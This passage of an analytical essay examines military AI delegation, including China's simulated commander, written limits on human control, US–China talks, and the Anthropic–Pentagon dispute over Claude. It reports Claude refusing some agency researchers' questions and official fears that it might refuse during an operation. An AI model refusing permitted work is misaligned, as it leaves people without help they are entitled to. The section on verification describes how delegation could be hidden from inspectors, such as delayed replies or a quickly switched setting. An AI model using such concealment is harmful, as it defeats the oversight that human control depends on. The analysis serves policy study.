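The closest thing to a machine commander in public reports is a "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University, which the South China Morning Post described in June 2024. It holds the top command in computer-run wargames and makes the decisions itself. Its designers built it because a large simulation has to run many times and senior officers can't sit through every run. They gave it a personality that they could adjust to resemble different generals. They also limited its memory so that it would forget things, one of the human traits that Cohen said language models lack.

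According to the newspaper, the virtual commander stays in the laboratory because the Communist Party insists on commanding the armed forces itself. That reason doesn't depend on how well the software performs, so better software would not remove it. Hill and Gerras expected authoritarian governments to prefer machines because soldiers might turn on their rulers. The virtual commander is a small piece of evidence against this, since a ruler who fears losing control of the army may also fear losing it to software.

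Later Chinese work looks more like advice. In 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that a system using DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, had assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds. They estimated that human planners would need 48 hours. The comparison is the researchers' own and doesn't measure the quality of the assessments.

In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles and found that Chinese experts had doubts too. They worried that their military lacked good data and secure networks, that commanders could not trust AI systems, and that the systems might cause escalation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military nevertheless wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries (*US, China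 leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

The United States and China want much the same thing from military AI, and for similar reasons. But the public evidence from China consists of a simulated commander, a claim about speed and considerable concern. None of it shows an operational system that would force the United States to hand decisions over to AI.

### Russia, Israel and Poland

There is less evidence about Russia. The Dead Hand system shows that Soviet leaders were willing to automate part of a nuclear response, and Gerasimov talked about robotic units a decade ago. Neither shows whether Russian headquarters now use AI to plan campaigns or, if they do, whether it advises or decides.

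Israel is a better documented case, though most of the evidence concerns targeting. Israel reportedly used its Lavender targeting system against Hamas, which had no comparable system, so an AI race with Hamas can't explain the decision. Israel more likely wanted to find many targets quickly. States can evidently have strong motives to adopt AI even when their rivals don't have it.

Poland's motive came from its allies. On 27 November 2026, its defence ministry signed a five-year deal worth about $300 million for the Maven Smart System, which American forces used in Iran. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reports that the defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, justified the deal by saying that no European company could offer the same capabilities and that NATO had already built Maven into its exercises. Poland did not announce that the software would make decisions by itself.

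| Programme | Reason given | Had a rival shown such a system? | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Agent Network | Race with unnamed adversaries | No, the strategy claims an American lead | Advice, and possibly some steps of a strike |
| US Thunderforge | Speed of modern war | None cited | Advice |
| Chinese virtual commander | Too few senior officers for repeated simulations | None cited | Decides, in simulation only |
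| Polish Maven purchase | Working with NATO | Allies already use it | Advice |

None of these governments has publicly handed strategic decisions to AI because a rival had done so. This is some evidence that a race to delegate isn't already under way, but it isn't strong evidence, because a government that learned of a rival's AI commander through spying would probably not publish the discovery. All four programmes make later delegation easier, because a headquarters that already relies on software for its options needs only a small change in procedure to let the software put some of them into effect.

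### What the written limits cover

Governments have also promised limits. The table lists the main ones.

| Limit | What it requires | Force | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Pentagon policy | Planning software and advice |
| Biden–Xi statement (November 2024) | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement | Conventional war, and advice before the decision |
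| Statements by seven nuclear-armed states | People keep control of nuclear use, in varying words | Mostly policy | Conventional war, Israel and North Korea |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | AI should not compromise the rule that people carry out a president's nuclear decision | Statement of policy in a statute | What the president hears before deciding |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command (2025) | States should keep human control | Recommendation | Conventional war |
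| Trump–Xi understanding (November 2026) | People take part in military decisions | Spoken | Any definition of taking part |

The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed limit. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before developers build them and again before troops use them. But the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and its call for "appropriate" human judgment allows very different levels of control. Because the directive is departmental policy, a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. Hegseth's strategy ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with his aims, and his board's power to waive non-statutory requirements could, on its face, extend to the directive.

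The seven states are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Jensen and colleagues say only that they have made the commitment "in some form", and what each commitment covers depends on its wording. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" a president's decision as well as carrying it out. That covers advice, but a person who reads and forwards a model's summary is arguably in the loop. Israel, one of the two states without a commitment, has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so a public promise about controlling them would be awkward.

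These promises also require little that governments don't already want. Few presidents want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them. Keeping such a promise for ten years is reassuring, but it doesn't show that a state would keep a promise not to use a machine it badly wanted.

The limits in the first five rows don't cover the order to send Blue's frigate through Red's cutters. The frigate has a human crew who would fire its guns, so the order doesn't turn it into an autonomous weapon, and no nuclear weapon is involved. Software could still have started the confrontation even if Blue and Red had adopted all of those limits.

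### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The arrangement in the last row of the table might cover the frigate. It came out of talks that began in September 2026, when American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). After a summit later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

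According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US-China dialogue would give each government a direct channel to warn the other about serious AI incidents. He said they would also share methods for testing models and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". A warning channel could help prevent flash wars, since Blue could tell Red that a sudden alert was a software fault. But this would work only if Blue admitted the fault and Red believed it.

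Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that people "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's term for AI) and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This covers much more than nuclear launch. But in Bessent's wording the AI still makes the decision and a person is only "involved", so an officer with an approve button might satisfy it. It is also unclear whether an action involving one frigate would count as "major".

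The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI "under human control", a phrase that doesn't mention the military. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so the two governments will have no shared text to consult if they later disagree about what they promised.

Liao supported the understanding but wanted a clear list of the decisions that must stay with people. He expected that without one, commanders under wartime pressure would rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said researchers had produced few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war. Negotiators would need such scenarios to know which decisions to list.

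### A supplier that refused

A company that sells AI to a military can also try to set limits. Anthropic did so for its model Claude and ended up in court with the Pentagon. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic said Claude could not yet conduct such warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Hegseth said no supplier would hold a veto over his department.

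On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to label the company a danger to national security while also treating it as essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. In March the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws and gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

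Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government. The government had dropped its claim that the company could secretly access Claude once it was running on military systems, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

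On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the court held the second law doesn't require the supplier to have bad intentions. It was enough that the department reasonably feared Claude might refuse to work during an operation and get people killed. The judges noted that Claude had refused some researchers' questions at another agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential military operation under its terms. The dissenting judge thought that this law, like the first, required malice.

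The California court had treated the refusals as minor. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

Both sides argued that Claude was unreliable, Anthropic because it did not trust the model to kill without supervision, and the Pentagon because the model might decline to help. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These doubts are a reason for caution about using any company's model in a military headquarters.

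On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that contractors who use Claude in government work face legal risk until a court decides otherwise.

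### Whether the supplier's limit held

In one sense Anthropic held its limit, because it never signed the new terms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in November that the military was not using Claude for "war activities". But the Pentagon had used Claude to support operations in Iran even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That report does not show that this use broke the two prohibitions.

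Refusing was expensive for Anthropic but did not ruin it. The company told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Investors still valued it at almost $2 trillion when it listed its shares in November. Refusing would be much harder for a small company that depended on the Pentagon for most of its income.

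One supplier's refusal can't stop a military from using another's product. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and the Pentagon needs only one to give way. If five companies could each supply a suitable model, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding the same limit under pressure, the chance that at least one would give way would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

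Suppliers could maintain a limit more easily if they all adopted it. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit use for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company published its account on 8 July 2026, the day Hegseth's 180-day deadline for putting "any lawful use" into AI contracts expired. It is unclear how these prohibitions fit with the "any lawful use" requirement.

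OpenAI's ban on high-stakes automated decisions is the only supplier's term here that might cover delegated command. It can still be avoided, because a decision that someone approves in five seconds is not formally automated. Anthropic's two prohibitions, as the California court described them, would not have stopped a military staff from asking Claude to plan a campaign or recommend a blockade. Michael complained on CNBC, however, that Anthropic's terms also ruled out "battlefield management applications".

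The courts' treatment of the war is another reason to doubt that limits will hold. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's AI supply during an active conflict. Judges may well defer to the military during a war, but that is when commanders are most tempted to ignore a limit on AI, so suppliers may find the courts least willing to help when they most need it.

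### Why limits on software are hard to check

Anthropic could not have known whether the Pentagon kept to its terms. The California court found that the limits were purely contractual, that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, and that it couldn't directly see how the military used its model. The military version of Claude recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. A foreign government would have far less ability to check compliance than Anthropic, which had built the model and signed a contract with the Pentagon.

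Poland, as a buyer, has the same problem. Kosiniak-Kamysz said his country would hold "all the tools and all the keys" to Maven because the servers and data would stay with its armed forces. Banner and Backbone points out that this settles where the data is but not who writes and updates the software. A country can hardly prove to a rival how its planning system works if it can't inspect the system itself.

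Blue's escort-planning software would be the same program whether it advised the commander or sent orders to the frigate. The difference might be one setting, which an officer could change in a minute once the arms inspectors had left. Red's satellites would show the frigate moving, but not whether the commander or the software had decided to move it.

If Blue's forces always answer within five seconds, no person can be thinking about the answer. But a slow reply doesn't prove that a person is involved, since Blue could program its software to wait ten minutes before answering.

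Visits to headquarters would help only somewhat. Suppose Red has hundreds of headquarters and lets software make the decisions in one in ten. Inspectors who visit ten at random have about a 35 per cent chance of missing every one that uses software, and would need 29 visits to be 95 per cent sure of finding at least one. This assumes they would recognise delegation when they saw it. Inspectors would learn more from full records, but these would also reveal Red's plans, its sensors and the weaknesses of its software, so each side has good reason to show less than the other needs. Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official who now works for OpenAI, advised American negotiators in November to watch what information they could expect in return for what they shared.

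### Evidence that restraint works

A long period without an AI-caused war would not by itself show that limits work, because it could equally mean that no military yet had a machine it wanted to put in charge. A limit is really tested only when a government has such a machine and believes that a rival may have one too, and the limit holds if the government still keeps people in charge.

Refusals would be the best evidence that U.S. limits hold. If officials reviewing weapons under Directive 3000.09 turned down a system that commanders wanted, and the secretary let the refusal stand, the directive would have changed what the military did. If they approve every system, developers may be submitting only good ones, or the review may be a formality, and the approval rate wouldn't show which. The Barrier Removal Board's decisions would also help, because they would show how often the board set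 aside a safety requirement to meet a deadline.

Costly steps would convince other states more than statements would. For example, a government could keep training planners and holding exercises without AI, which rivals could partly observe through its budgets, staff colleges and the exercises themselves. This would show that people were still able to make the decisions, but not whether they actually made them.

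The incident channel could provide another sign. If Blue used it to report a fault that made Blue look incompetent, and Red's own sensors later confirmed the report, Red would have some reason to believe the next message. If the two governments used the channel only to complain about each other, neither would have much reason to trust it.

The two sides could also test a narrow promise before attempting a broad one. They might agree that a named person must approve any warship's movement within 20 miles of the island, and let observers from a neutral state attend exercises on both sides. While a ship was approaching the line, the observers would disconnect the planning software for an hour without warning. They would ask the named person, separately from her staff, what she had ordered and why. If she couldn't explain the order, or if no orders went out until the software came back, the promise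 would have failed in conditions much easier than a war. A successful test would show only that one headquarters had kept the promise while it knew it was being observed.
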